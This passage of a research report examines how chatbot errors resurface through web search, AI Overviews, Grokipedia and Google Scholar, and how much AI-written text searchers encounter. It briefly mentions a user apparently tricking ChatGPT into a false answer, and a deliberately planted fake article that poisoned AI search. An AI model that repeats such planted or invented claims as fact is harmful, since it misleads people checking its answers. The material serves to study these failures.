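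A sloppier site that is fully independent of the chatbot but accepts 30% of false claims would repeat 30% of the chatbot's mistakes. If both sites confirm true claims equally often, the reference site is the better check when the correlation is below about 0.38, and the worse one above that. If the reference site accepted only 2% of false claims, it could repeat at most 20% of the chatbot's mistakes, so it would be the better check at any correlation. A dependent source can therefore be the better check if it is accurate enough, but a modest advantage in accuracy isn't enough when its errors overlap heavily with the chatbot's.

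Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open models. Judging claims from the models' internal activity instead of their written answers reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. The models' errors were just as correlated as before, so the whole gain came from better accuracy. In one version of the test, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, that share rose slightly.

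Voting among dependent programs also helps, though less than it would if their failures were independent. In the 1986 experiment, single programs failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and groups of three that voted failed on about 40. Given the programs' individual failure rates, the groups would have failed on about one per million if failures were independent. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reviewed later work and similarly concluded that separate versions improve reliability somewhat, but that it is hard to know how much in a particular case.

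In the AI repeat, voting in groups of three removed the mistakes that one program made alone but left the shared ones. It cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and more than two thirds of the groups never failed. But the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, close to the 419 inputs on which programs in every language had failed together. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. They found that voting achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the programs came from the same model.

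Adding weaker sources to a good one can make the combined answer less accurate. In the test on Colombian law, the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. A person who doubts a chatbot may therefore learn more from one source with a much better record on the subject than from several more chatbots. An AI Overview that draws on a hospital's website could be such a source, even if the same company built the chatbot. Its agreement with the chatbot would still be weaker evidence than its accuracy suggests, because comparing the two can't reveal mistakes they share.

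## Model errors that came back as search results

Before a language model's mistake can mislead someone who checks it by web search, somebody must publish the mistake on a web page, a search engine must show that page or build a summary from it, and the person checking must accept the result as confirmation. Since 2023, journalists, librarians and consultants have traced a handful of falsehoods through some, but not all, of these steps.

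### Kenya and the melted egg

In August 2023, people who searched Google for African countries beginning with K got a featured snippet that said there were none. According to the snippet, the closest was Kenya, which "is actually spelled with a 'K' sound". ChatGPT had written this text, and Google's software took it from Emergent Mind, Matt Mazur's website of examples of ChatGPT's output, including its mistakes.

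Futurism's *Google's Search AI Is Absolutely Horrible at Geography* (2023) reported that Google's experimental AI summary paraphrased the same page. A user of Kagi, a smaller search engine, found that its quick answer did too. The Atlantic's *AI Search Is Turning Into the Problem Everyone Worried About* (2023) reported that by November, Google was taking the snippet from Hacker News, a message board where somebody had quoted Emergent Mind. A person who saw the claim in all these places would have seen one ChatGPT transcript four times. The Kagi user thought somebody had tricked ChatGPT into giving the answer, so the model might not normally have made this mistake.

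Google knew about the snippet and left it up. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president for search, told The Atlantic that staff manually remove snippets that break company policy, but not those that are merely false and harmless. They try to improve the software instead.

A more dangerous text from Emergent Mind disappeared within days. The British fact-checker Full Fact found two snippets that recommended eating glass, one of them for weight loss. Mazur told Full Fact that ChatGPT had produced the text when somebody asked it to lie (*Google snippets falsely claimed eating glass has health benefits*, 2023). He wrote in *Emergent Mind in The Atlantic* (2023) that he quickly removed the page. Both snippets had gone by 15 November, but the one about the letter K was still there.

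In September 2023, the game designer Tyler Glaiel asked Google "can you melt eggs" and got a snippet with the false answer that an egg can be melted. The text came from Quora, a question-and-answer site that had begun to place AI-written answers above those of its users. According to We Got This Covered's *Can you melt eggs?*, a user had correctly answered no just below the AI answer on Quora. Google's experimental AI summary also gave the wrong answer and suggested using a microwave, but nobody established whether that error came from the Quora page or arose independently.

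The technology site Ars Technica confirmed the error and wrote about it. Google began to quote that article, so the snippet changed to "No, eggs cannot be melted". But at least one searcher still got a yes, which Google now attributed to the same article.

In both cases, it is clear how the error got from the model to the search page. But few people need to check whether Kenya begins with K, and the errors became known because they were absurd enough to share. A believable error in the same position might have gone unnoticed.

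### A Google update that never happened

Several times a year, Google makes a broad change, called a core update, to its ranking software. Website owners follow these updates closely because they can sharply cut a site's traffic. Many owners rely on consultants in search engine optimisation (SEO), the trade of helping pages rank higher.

In September 2025 the SEO consultant Lily Ray asked Perplexity, an AI search service, for recent SEO news. It described a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update" that rewarded deeper expertise. Ray knew that Google had not named its core updates for years and that "Perspectives" was already the name of a search feature. Ray (2026) reports in *The AI Slop Loop* that the update never took place and that the two pages Perplexity cited were both AI-written posts on SEO agencies' blogs.

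Ray made the mistake public on X on 26 September, as the SEO agency Stan Ventures reported, and Perplexity's chief executive alerted the company's head of search. In 2026 Ray could still get confident descriptions of the update from ChatGPT, AI Mode and AI Overviews. When Ray questioned the model further, its replies suggested that the update wasn't real. The follow-up question therefore exposed the error, but only someone with a reason to doubt the first answer would have asked it.

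Ray's working theory is that the detail was made up in one AI-written article and that other sites' automated systems copied it until it appeared to have several sources. Nobody has identified the first article, and the claim that models wrote the posts rests on her judgement of them.

The same thing happened around a real Google core update, which ran from 27 March to 8 April 2026, according to *Google March Core Update Visibility Shifts & Patterns In the US* (Solis, 2026). Before the update finished, Ray found several AI-written articles about its "winners and losers" that named no winning or losing sites.

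One marketing blog seems to have reported a Google core update before it began. *Google's March 2026 Core Update* (2026) said that Google had confirmed a core update after traffic fell around 16 March. A later version, *Google's March 2026 Spam / Core Update* (2026), opens with a note that the core update is only now starting and that the article is about an earlier change aimed at spam. Both versions put the disruption at 3.2 times December's. There is no evidence that a model wrote the article, and a person in a hurry could have made this mistake.

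Ray also tested how easily such a story spreads. In January 2026 she published an AI-written article on her own site about a core update she had made up, and within 24 hours an AI Overview repeated it as fact. Later that month a website owner called foxyalicia asked for help on a webmaster forum. *Google AI Reporting on Fake Core Update News Reports* (foxyalicia, 2026) describes Google's AI giving details of an "Authenticity Update" that had supposedly started on 14 January.

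The website owner, foxyalicia, had checked Google's own list of core updates, which did not include this one. None of the experts foxyalicia followed had mentioned it either. But Ray, a known expert, appeared to confirm it. The post ends by asking what an average publisher is expected to believe. Ray replied the same day that there had been no update and that the article was an experiment.

This is a rare record of an ordinary person who checked an AI answer and ended up unsure. It is a mixed example because a human planted the falsehood, and Google's official list had the right answer for anyone who trusted it over the AI Overview, though most subjects have no such list.

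### Grokipedia

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, launched an encyclopedia called Grokipedia on 27 October 2025. The company's model, Grok, had generated or rewritten its 885,279 articles, though some were close copies of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's article on the Canadian singer Feist reported that her father had died in May 2021 and cited a 2017 magazine article as evidence, as Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Is Eating Itself & The SEO Industry Is The Source* (2026) points out.

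Early in 2026 the Guardian asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2, more than a dozen questions. According to Tech Digest, ChatGPT cited Grokipedia nine times, on obscure subjects rather than well-known ones such as the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Some answers were about Sir Richard Evans, a British historian who was an expert witness in the libel trial involving the Holocaust denier David Irving. Digitec reported that these answers repeated demonstrably false details from Grokipedia, one of which the Guardian had already debunked.

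ChatGPT repeated the claim despite the newspaper's correction, whereas Google's snippet in the egg case changed once a correction existed. According to heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia*, ChatGPT also gave answers that clearly came from Grokipedia without listing it as a source. A reader who distrusts Grokipedia can't discount its claims if the answer doesn't mention it. OpenAI replied that it aims to draw on a variety of public sources and viewpoints, according to DigiBanglaTech's *ChatGPT Now References xAI's Grokipedia in Responses*.

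No report shows where Grok got the false details about Evans, and it may have copied them from a page that a person wrote. Their source makes little difference to someone who looks up Evans, but it affects how much AI is to blame.

The Verge's *ChatGPT isn't the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk's Grokipedia* reported that Google's Gemini, AI Mode and AI Overviews also cited Grokipedia, but described the site as a minor source overall. The marketing firm Profound estimated that Grokipedia made up 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations, according to Storyboard18. The SEO company Ahrefs found it in about 8,600 Gemini answers and 567 AI Overviews. Ahrefs' *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* suggests that AI Overviews cited it less readily than ChatGPT did because they depend heavily on ordinary search results, where Grokipedia ranked low.

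By mid-February 2026, Grokipedia had lost most of its visibility on Google. AI Overviews stopped citing it at almost the same time, and ChatGPT had stopped by March, according to Stan Ventures (2026), an SEO company and a weak source for this. Grokipedia still had many errors in November, when Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, nevertheless praised its ability to find obscure details online.

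### Papers that don't exist

Invented academic references are the best-studied case because a cited paper either exists or it doesn't. When asked for sources, a chatbot without web search can produce a plausible combination of authors, title, journal and year for a paper that doesn't exist. People who doubt the reference often paste its title into Google Scholar, a free search engine for academic work, and may find the title there.

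Tay explains that Google Scholar's software reads the bibliography of each article in its index and tries to match every reference to a known document. If it finds no match, it may create a record from the reference alone, with "[CITATION]" in front of the title. Tay suspects that it does this only after several articles have cited the same work. The record has no abstract and usually no link to a text, but it shows how many articles cite the work.

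A "[CITATION]" record lets scholars count citations to a work even when it may exist only in print or a misspelt name may have prevented a match. But the record shows only that the reference appears in somebody's bibliography. If a chatbot invented the reference and an author pasted it into a paper, the record comes from that invented reference and can't confirm it. Library software can make this worse by turning a reference in an online journal into what looks like a catalogue entry, with an option to order a copy.

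Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, received a manuscript as a journal editor that cited him as the author of "Education governance and datafication", a paper he had never written. A Google search turned up the same title with a different journal and an added co-author, Nelli Piattoeva, with whom he has written other work (Williamson 2026, *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*).

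Tay investigated a nonexistent paper that had 43 citations on Google Scholar. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find it, ChatGPT searched the web, replied that the paper existed and pointed to another journal's web page, which only cited the paper. A paid version sometimes found a post in which the supposed authors disowned it, but the result changed with the wording of the question. Tay already knew the paper was fake, but a student could easily have run the same search and believed the answer.

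A later study gathered 137 papers that cited some version of this reference. Nearly 30% of the versions were duplicates. The rest combined real authors, journals, dates and keywords in different ways, and Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* describes them as products of a predictable pattern. Many of the citing authors therefore probably didn't copy the reference from each other. Their chatbots may have separately invented similar papers because they had all learned which scholars write about data in education. Tay suspects that Google Scholar then matches some of these variants to a single record. If so, a searcher would see one much-cited paper instead of many similar inventions.

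People can also create and spread such references without AI. *GhostCite* (2026), an analysis of citations in computer science, describes an invalid reference that appeared in 16 papers at major AI conferences and had 220 citations on Google Scholar. It also describes a prominent paper that got a reference's details wrong and later papers that copied the mistake. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe's *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found a nonexistent paper listed in Google Scholar and cited by others. An author can import such an entry with ordinary reference-management software, so a fake reference in a paper doesn't prove that the paper's author used AI.

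### An audit of 2.5 million papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, dealt with this by comparing references from before and after the release of ChatGPT. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers published since 2020. They searched for each title in an index built from two large databases of academic work, and found 95.1% of them. They then used a small language model to remove references to things other than academic works, such as news stories, and to correct titles that the software had misread. After a second search, 1.54% still had no match, and they looked those up on Google Scholar.

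Some real works still had no match after all this, because of misprints or because no database listed them. The share stayed fairly steady until late 2022 and then rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues treated the earlier level as ordinary error and attributed the increase to AI:

invented references ≈ unmatched references − unmatched references expected at the earlier rate

This gives an estimate for the whole literature but can't say whether any particular reference is fake. The results for August 2025 were:

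| Collection | Contents | Estimated share of references invented | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Papers in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical articles | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references in these four collections for all of 2025, assuming the trends up to August continued. Nearly two thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, of which they analysed a 10% sample.

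Anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate the estimate. But subfields where more of the writing looked AI-generated also had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), which supports AI as a major cause. The method checks only titles, so it would miss a fake reference that combines a real title with invented authors.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked suspicious references in computing education papers by hand and found that most were ordinary errors. It confirmed 30 invented references, all in papers from 2025 and 2026. At one 2026 conference, 2.3% of papers had at least one invented reference. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, by Naddaf and Quill, reports an analysis by the journal Nature which suggests that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 may contain invalid AI-generated references.

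A reference picked at random from a recent paper is still almost certainly real. Someone checking a chatbot's reference can be less sure, because a model produced the title they are searching for, and other models may have produced the same title for other authors.

Zhao and colleagues also looked for references that match no real publication but are already listed in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. The rate of these references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections. The audit had to rely on Google Scholar at its last step, where it accepted a reference if Google Scholar showed consistent evidence that several papers had cited the same title. Under that rule, Williamson's nonexistent paper could count as real, so the estimate of 146,932 may leave out the fakes most likely to convince a person searching for them.

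Editors and reviewers catch few of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references in papers submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. The same team tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the suspected invented references remained. Retraction Watch reported in *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* that an editorial by a journal's own editors cited papers that don't exist.

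People who notice these errors often know something that an ordinary searcher doesn't. Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a dental journal had cited his work, but he didn't recognise the title of the cited paper. He had posted a preprint with a similar title in 2021. A patient outsider can also find such errors. Retraction Watch reported that a hospital librarian in England found what she called a "preposterous number" of nonexistent sources in one published article. The article's author said she had submitted the wrong reference list, and her first replacement contained more nonexistent sources.

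Journals can correct an article, but a fake reference may survive in other papers and in Google Scholar. Tay reports that arXiv now bans authors for one year if their paper plainly contains AI-written material nobody checked, such as invented references. That may reduce the number of new fakes. Curated databases that list only works they can match are safer to search.

### How much of the path each case documents

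The cases differ in how firmly anyone has established that a model made the original error, and in whether a real person's check failed.

| Case | Did a model originate it? | What repeated it | Person recorded as misled after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| African countries with K | Yes, perhaps after a user tricked it | Google snippet and AI summary, Kagi | None |
| Melting eggs | Yes | Google snippet | None |
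| September 2025 update | Probably | Perplexity, ChatGPT, Google's AI | None |
| January 2026 update | No, a person planted it in an AI-written article | AI Overview, ChatGPT | One, left unsure |
| Richard Evans | Unclear | ChatGPT | None |
| "Education governance and datafication" | Unclear, perhaps many times over | Google Scholar, ChatGPT | Unknown |

The people who cited Williamson's nonexistent paper were presumably misled, unless they didn't care whether it existed. Nobody knows how many of them looked it up first. Ray mentions a client who sent her false advice from an AI-written blog without realising it, but does not say that the client had tried to check it.

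Almost everyone who reported these errors already knew the right answer or had a professional reason to be suspicious. Someone who believes a false search result has no reason to report it, so the lack of recorded victims is weak evidence of how many there are.

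## How much machine-written text a searcher meets

Published figures for how much AI text a searcher meets run from 3% to 97%, mainly because they measure different things. Some give the share of web pages that contain AI text, some the share of AI-written pages among the sources that AI search cites, and some the share of searches that bring up an AI summary. These figures aren't interchangeable, because an AI summary may draw only on pages written by people, and an AI-written page may appear in an ordinary list of links.

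### AI text on web pages

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of regular web snapshots. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

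AI text is less common on the websites that others link to most. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by PageRank, a score that rises as more high-scoring sites link to a site. In the top group of about 900 sites, which includes the Internet Archive, Harvard and the Financial Times, 11.6% of pages contained AI text. The share was 27.5% in the bottom group, which holds nine tenths of all websites, mostly those of small businesses, local organisations and individuals. Google treats links from prominent websites as a sign of quality, so its ordinary results probably contain less AI text than the web as a whole. This advantage is smaller for obscure questions that only small sites discuss.

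The share was also higher on .com addresses (29.5%) than on .org (14.6%), .edu (6.1%) or .gov (5.8%). AI text appeared on 32.8% of pages written only in English and on 17.0% of pages with no English, so someone who checks an answer in English is searching the part of the web where AI text is most common.

These estimates leave out pages behind a login, sites that block crawlers, pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and most social media posts.

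### Correcting for detector errors

An AI-text detector flags some pages that people wrote and misses some that models wrote. If researchers know how often it makes each mistake, they can estimate the true share from the share it flags:

true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

Correcting for a detector's errors can raise or lower the estimated share of AI pages. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 4.5% of human pages (its false positive rate) and catches 72% of AI pages (its detection rate). If it flags 20% of a sample, the true share of AI pages is about 23%. If it flags 10%, the true share is about 8%, because false positives make up more of the flags.

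Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version, in which the false positive rate varies with a page's language, length, type of address and links. They measured that rate on 30 snapshots from before 2022, when the web had almost no AI text, so nearly every flag had to be a mistake. Their main detector, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5% of the old English-only pages and 28.5% of the old pages that mixed English with another language. A newer commercial detector from the same company flagged two of 20,100 old pages, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged, which supports treating Open Pangram's flags on those pages as errors.

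In tests on texts known to come from language models, Open Pangram detected 72% of the English texts in one standard collection, but only 36% of texts in other languages. Much of this test material came from 2023 models, so the rates may be different for pages written in 2026.

They added a second detector, Binoculars, which uses a different method, and found that both detectors wrongly flagged the same old English-language pages about as often as chance would predict. They left the commercial detector out of the estimate because it tended to miss the same AI texts as Open Pangram, so including it would have counted the same evidence twice. But Binoculars was hardly better than chance on real web pages, so the 24% estimate depends mostly on Open Pangram.

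Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same main detector in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, but got a much lower figure. They found signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. They did not correct for errors, and they seem to have used a stricter cut-off, since they flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. With that false positive rate, the detector would have to miss about 70% of AI pages to turn a true share of 33% into 10%. Visokay and colleagues also excluded very short pages, which may account for some of the difference. The share for English pages is therefore much less certain than the narrow range of 32.2% to 33.4% from Visokay and colleagues suggests. Both studies found far less AI text on .edu and .gov pages than on .com pages.

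### Half of new articles, a quarter of all pages

Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* gives a figure about twice the 24%. Graphite ran three detectors on 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl and averaged the results. By this measure, 36% of new articles were mainly AI-written a year after ChatGPT's release, and about half have been since early 2025.

Graphite measured articles published in a given period, while Visokay and colleagues measured all pages online at a given time. The AI share can differ greatly between the two. For example, a website with 1,000 pages from before ChatGPT might add 100 articles a year, half of them by AI. The AI share of its new articles would be 50% from the start, but the AI share of all its pages would be only 4.5% after one year (50 of 1,100) and 16.7% after five years (250 of 1,500). Pew Research Center found the same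 contrast within one sample, with signs of AI on 10% of all pages and on 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release. Pew notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date that software can read, and these may not be typical.

A constant flow doesn't explain why the stock has been growing faster, because in the example the AI share rises a little more slowly each year. On the real web, growth may be speeding up because people publish more in total, rewrite old pages with AI, or put AI text on shop and company pages, which Graphite didn't count.

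The most useful figure for a person checking an answer depends on the question. For a search about last month's election, the share among new articles is the better guide, because the search can return only recent reports. That share is less useful for a search about Roman clocks, which can still return pages from 2010.

### AI-written pages among the results and citations

Searchers see only the pages that a search engine or chatbot selects. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* found that AI had written 14% of the articles ranking in Google and 18% of those that chatbots cited. Both figures are well below AI's share of new articles.

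The measured share of AI-written pages also depends heavily on how such pages are defined. In Graphite's *AI Content & Search*, purely AI-written pages made up about 3% of ordinary search results, but pages with more than half AI text made up 12%. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) notes that many articles are no longer purely the work of a person or a model. Detectors differ most on these mixed texts. In a test by Visokay and colleagues, Open Pangram flagged 94% of texts that people had co-written with a model, and Binoculars flagged 34%.

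The two main studies of citations disagree widely about how many cited pages are AI-written. Allaham and Diakopoulos classed about 16% of readable cited pages as AI-written overall, with 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. Graphite found 38.9% for ChatGPT in January 2026 and 42.7% in June.

The choice of questions probably explains most of this gap. Graphite's sample had 843 questions that compare named things, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco, and 159 general ones, such as how to improve one's personal branding. AI-written pages made up 41.1% of the citations for the comparisons and 20.6% for the general questions in January, and 45.8% and 27.5% in June. Comparison questions attract marketing, whereas Allaham and Diakopoulos asked about politics, health and the environment. Wikipedia and several government sites were among the sites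 cited most often by the four services they tested.

Mixed texts account for a few percentage points at most. Graphite counted a page as AI-written if its detector, GPTZero, labelled it "Mixed". In Graphite's other study, 6.4% of the new articles got that label. Allaham and Diakopoulos excluded pages that their detector, a version of Pangram, labelled "Possibly AI". Including them would have raised the overall figure only from 16.0% to 17.4%.

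The choice of detector may matter even less. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram and GPTZero on 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as AI-written. Pangram missed 31% and GPTZero missed 30%. Graphite, in contrast, reported that GPTZero missed fewer than one in 1,000 of the articles Graphite had asked models to write. The difference may arise because publishers edit AI text in ways that hide it, or because people wrote some of the articles on the seven sites. If Pangram missed 31% of AI-written pages throughout the audit and made no false alarms, the true share of AI-written citations would be about 23% instead of 16%.

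The 7.3% for ChatGPT is also too low because it is a share of all the pages ChatGPT cited, including those the researchers' software couldn't read. If ChatGPT's links were as readable as the rest, the share among readable pages would be about 10%. This is still half of Graphite's figure for general questions, but a proper comparison would need the same questions and detector.

An AI-written page can be accurate. Allaham and Diakopoulos flagged some pages on PubMed Central, the US government's archive of biomedical papers. A detector may flag a sound paper because a researcher had a model polish its English. They also flagged 28 pages from factually.co, which describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool" and admits that "accuracy is hard". Someone who follows a chatbot's link there to check a claim would be checking one AI answer against another.

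Most pages flagged as AI-written came from sites that readers are unlikely to know. The 25 most-cited websites supplied only 2.9% of them, and two thirds of the sites with any flagged page had just one. Readers therefore can't avoid AI-written sources by learning a short list of sites.

### Searches that show an AI summary

The share of Google searches that return an AI Overview depends heavily on which queries researchers test. Xu and colleagues found one on 13.7% of 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, found one on 51.5% of 5,000 queries chosen to represent real users' searches. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found one on 97% of its English queries.

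| Study | Queries | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending, not phrased as questions | 9.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending, phrased as questions | 64.7% |
| Grossman and colleagues | Shopping keywords | 17.4% |
| Grossman and colleagues | Representative user queries | 51.5% |
| Grossman and colleagues | Complex questions from Reddit | 94.6% |

The average overview rate for trending queries is low because few of them are questions. The figures from Xu and colleagues imply that only about 8% of the queries in their sample were questions. If half had been questions, the same rates would have given an average of 37%. Trending queries also tend to concern current events, and Google says it holds overviews back on rapidly changing topics. Grossman and colleagues also found a low rate for trending queries, 8.1%.

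The wording of a query has a smaller effect than these comparisons suggest. Grossman and colleagues used a model to turn 1,000 questions into keywords, so that "when was the first cell phone call made", for example, became "first cell phone call". The share with an overview fell from 86.2% to 76.5%. Most of the difference between questions and other queries therefore seems to come from what people want to know, since a factual question brings up an overview more often than a shopping search, however it is phrased. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which used real searches from March 2025, also found more overviews on longer queries, questions and full sentences.

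Google's decisions also change the rates. When Aral and colleagues repeated their 2024 queries in 2025, the share of US queries that returned an AI answer had risen from 42% to 67%. For queries about Covid, the worldwide share had risen from 1% to 66%. Because the queries were identical, changes in how people search can't explain these increases. A rate from one year may therefore be badly wrong for the next.

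A person who types a factual question to check a chatbot's answer should therefore expect a summary in most cases. The citation figures above are for chatbots, so it is harder to say how often these summaries cite AI-written pages. AI Overviews cited about nine pages on average in the tests by Grossman and colleagues. If each of those links had an independent 16% chance of leading to an AI-written page, the rate Allaham and Diakopoulos found for chatbots, about 80% of overviews would cite at least one. The real figure would be lower if AI-written pages cluster on certain questions, as Graphite's results suggest.

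Someone checking a chatbot's answer most needs to know how often the page or summary they find repeats the chatbot's mistake. Even an exact figure for how much machine-written text searchers meet would not show this. None of these studies measured it, because they all started from random pages or lists of queries rather than from wrong chatbot answers.

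## Why search systems pick up and repeat machine-written pages

Search software indexes web pages, ranks them, selects passages for an AI answer and cites some of them. An AI-written page can have an advantage or a disadvantage at each step.

### From a published page to a repeated answer

The search engine first adds the page to its index, which doesn't require the page to be true. This can happen quickly. An AI Overview repeated Lily Ray's invented core update within 24 hours of its publication.

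Ranking software then sorts the pages that might answer a query. An older method called BM25 scores a page by how often the query's words occur in it, giving more weight to rare words and adjusting for the page's length. A neural retriever uses a language model to turn the query and each page into long lists of numbers, and ranks pages by how well their numbers match the query's, so it can find a relevant page that uses different words from the query. Some systems add a re-ranker, a slower model that processes the query together with each of the top pages and reorders them.

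To produce an AI answer, the software also has to choose which passages to put in the model's context, the text the model reads before it writes. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews, Gemini and ordinary Google search drew on largely different sources. On average, any two of these systems shared less than 20% of all the sources that either one used. Ordinary search was more likely to return popular websites and those of government and educational institutions, where AI text is rarer. A site's reputation may therefore protect AI summaries from machine-written text less than it protects the list of links.

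A recent date can also raise a page's ranking. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) added invented dates to passages without changing their text, and all seven models it tested as re-rankers moved passages with newer dates up. This favours a new AI-written article over an old reference page, but it would equally favour a new correction.

Finally, the model writes its answer and cites some of the passages. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) lists traits that help a page at this stage, including clear headings, concise and self-contained text, and claims attributed to credible sources. A chatbot can produce a page that looks like this in seconds, whether or not the sources it names exist.

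### Ranking models that favour AI text

*Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ranking software treats human and AI text equally. The researchers had the model Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts and about 110,000 Wikipedia passages, then mixed the rewrites with the originals. Each rewrite had the same meaning as its original, so an unbiased ranker should have put the rewrite above the original about half the time.

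On the scientific abstracts, a neural retriever called ANCE ranked the human version of the right abstract first for 15.3% of queries and the AI version first for 24.7%. The other three neural retrievers also ranked the AI version first more often. BM25 ranked the human version first for 26.7% of queries and the AI version first for 21.0%. But after a re-ranker called monoT5 reordered BM25's top 100 results, the AI version came first for 39.7% of queries and the human version for 19.7%.

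Later studies reproduced this result but traced it to the retrievers' training. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) noticed that all four neural retrievers had learned from MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of real search questions with passages marked as relevant. Before this training, the retriever Contriever ranked the human abstract first 27.7% of the time and the AI rewrite first 22.7% of the time. After it, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. Other retrievers tested before such training favoured human text on one collection and AI text on another.

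Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, found the same pattern in a larger test of 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five trained mainly on relevance labels favoured AI text on every collection, though some of the differences could be due to chance. General-purpose models gave mixed results, and one ranked human text higher on 12 of the 14 collections.

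It is less clear what these retrievers respond to. Dai and colleagues pointed out that AI text is more predictable to a language model, and *Perplexity Trap* (2025) developed this into a full explanation of the bias. Huang and colleagues found that the passages marked as relevant in MS MARCO are also more predictable than the rest, so a retriever could learn to treat predictability as a sign of relevance. But the correlation between a passage's unpredictability and its score was only about −0.02 to −0.03, far too weak to explain the bias alone. Xion and Nejdl measured predictability with the retrievers' own internal models and found that it matched relevance hardly better than chance.

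A common type of retriever therefore does have this bias, but developers can avoid it. Huang and colleagues reduced it by changing the training examples and by adjusting retrievers that were already trained. Outsiders can't inspect Google's ranking models for it. But Graphite found that AI-written articles are much rarer in Google's results than among new articles, which suggests that links and reputation outweigh any such bias there. Links and reputation may help less on an obscure question for which no page has many links.

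### The Naver experiments

BM25 tended to favour human text over a model's rewording of it, but writers who want traffic choose words that help their pages rank. So when Yu and colleagues at Naver simulated a web filling up with articles merged from Google results, they told the model writing the articles, OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano, to act as a search specialist and include distinctive keywords from the original pages.

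In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues added harmful pages instead. The model wrote a clickbait draft without seeing the original pages, then replaced names and numbers with plausible false ones. They ran both experiments twice, once with BM25 as the ranker and once with GPT-5-nano.

| AI share of all pages | Merged articles in top ten, BM25 | Merged articles in top ten, GPT-5-nano | Harmful pages in top ten, BM25 | Harmful pages in top ten, GPT-5-nano |
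|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 14% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 24% | 0.01% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 19% | 0.09% |

With both rankers, the merged articles took a larger share of the top ten places than they had of the pages overall. By the end of the BM25 run, they also made up 87% of the pages the answering model cited, but its answers stayed about as accurate as before.

BM25 let through far more harmful pages than GPT-5-nano did, although harmful pages still made up a smaller share of BM25's results than of the pool. The answering model almost never cited these pages, and its accuracy with BM25 fell only from 68.2% to 65.6%. A person reading the ten results would find about two harmful pages, with no answering model to filter them out.

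GPT-5-nano may not filter out ordinary chatbot mistakes as well as it filtered out the harmful pages. Those pages were clickbait and drew on none of the original pages, so the ranker may have rejected them for their style or their poor match to the question, without detecting anything false. An ordinary mistake usually appears in a clear, relevant article, and GPT-5-nano gave such articles eight of the top ten places. Yu and colleagues didn't test a merged article with one wrong detail, which would be much closer to the problem facing someone checking an answer.

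### Graphite's simulations

The Naver articles were based on web pages, so they don't show what happens when a model reads articles based on its own answers. Druck and Smith simulated this feedback loop for Graphite. They did 1,528 runs on 1,019 questions, using some questions in several versions of the simulation. In each round, the model answered the question ten times and expanded one or more of its answers into articles, with instructions not to change the answer.

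The three designs differed in how they added these articles to the pages for the next round. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2 Chat, the version ChatGPT used at the time, on 101 questions that compare named things and 57 general ones.

| Design | Change in each round | Rounds | Comparison questions that collapsed | General questions that collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
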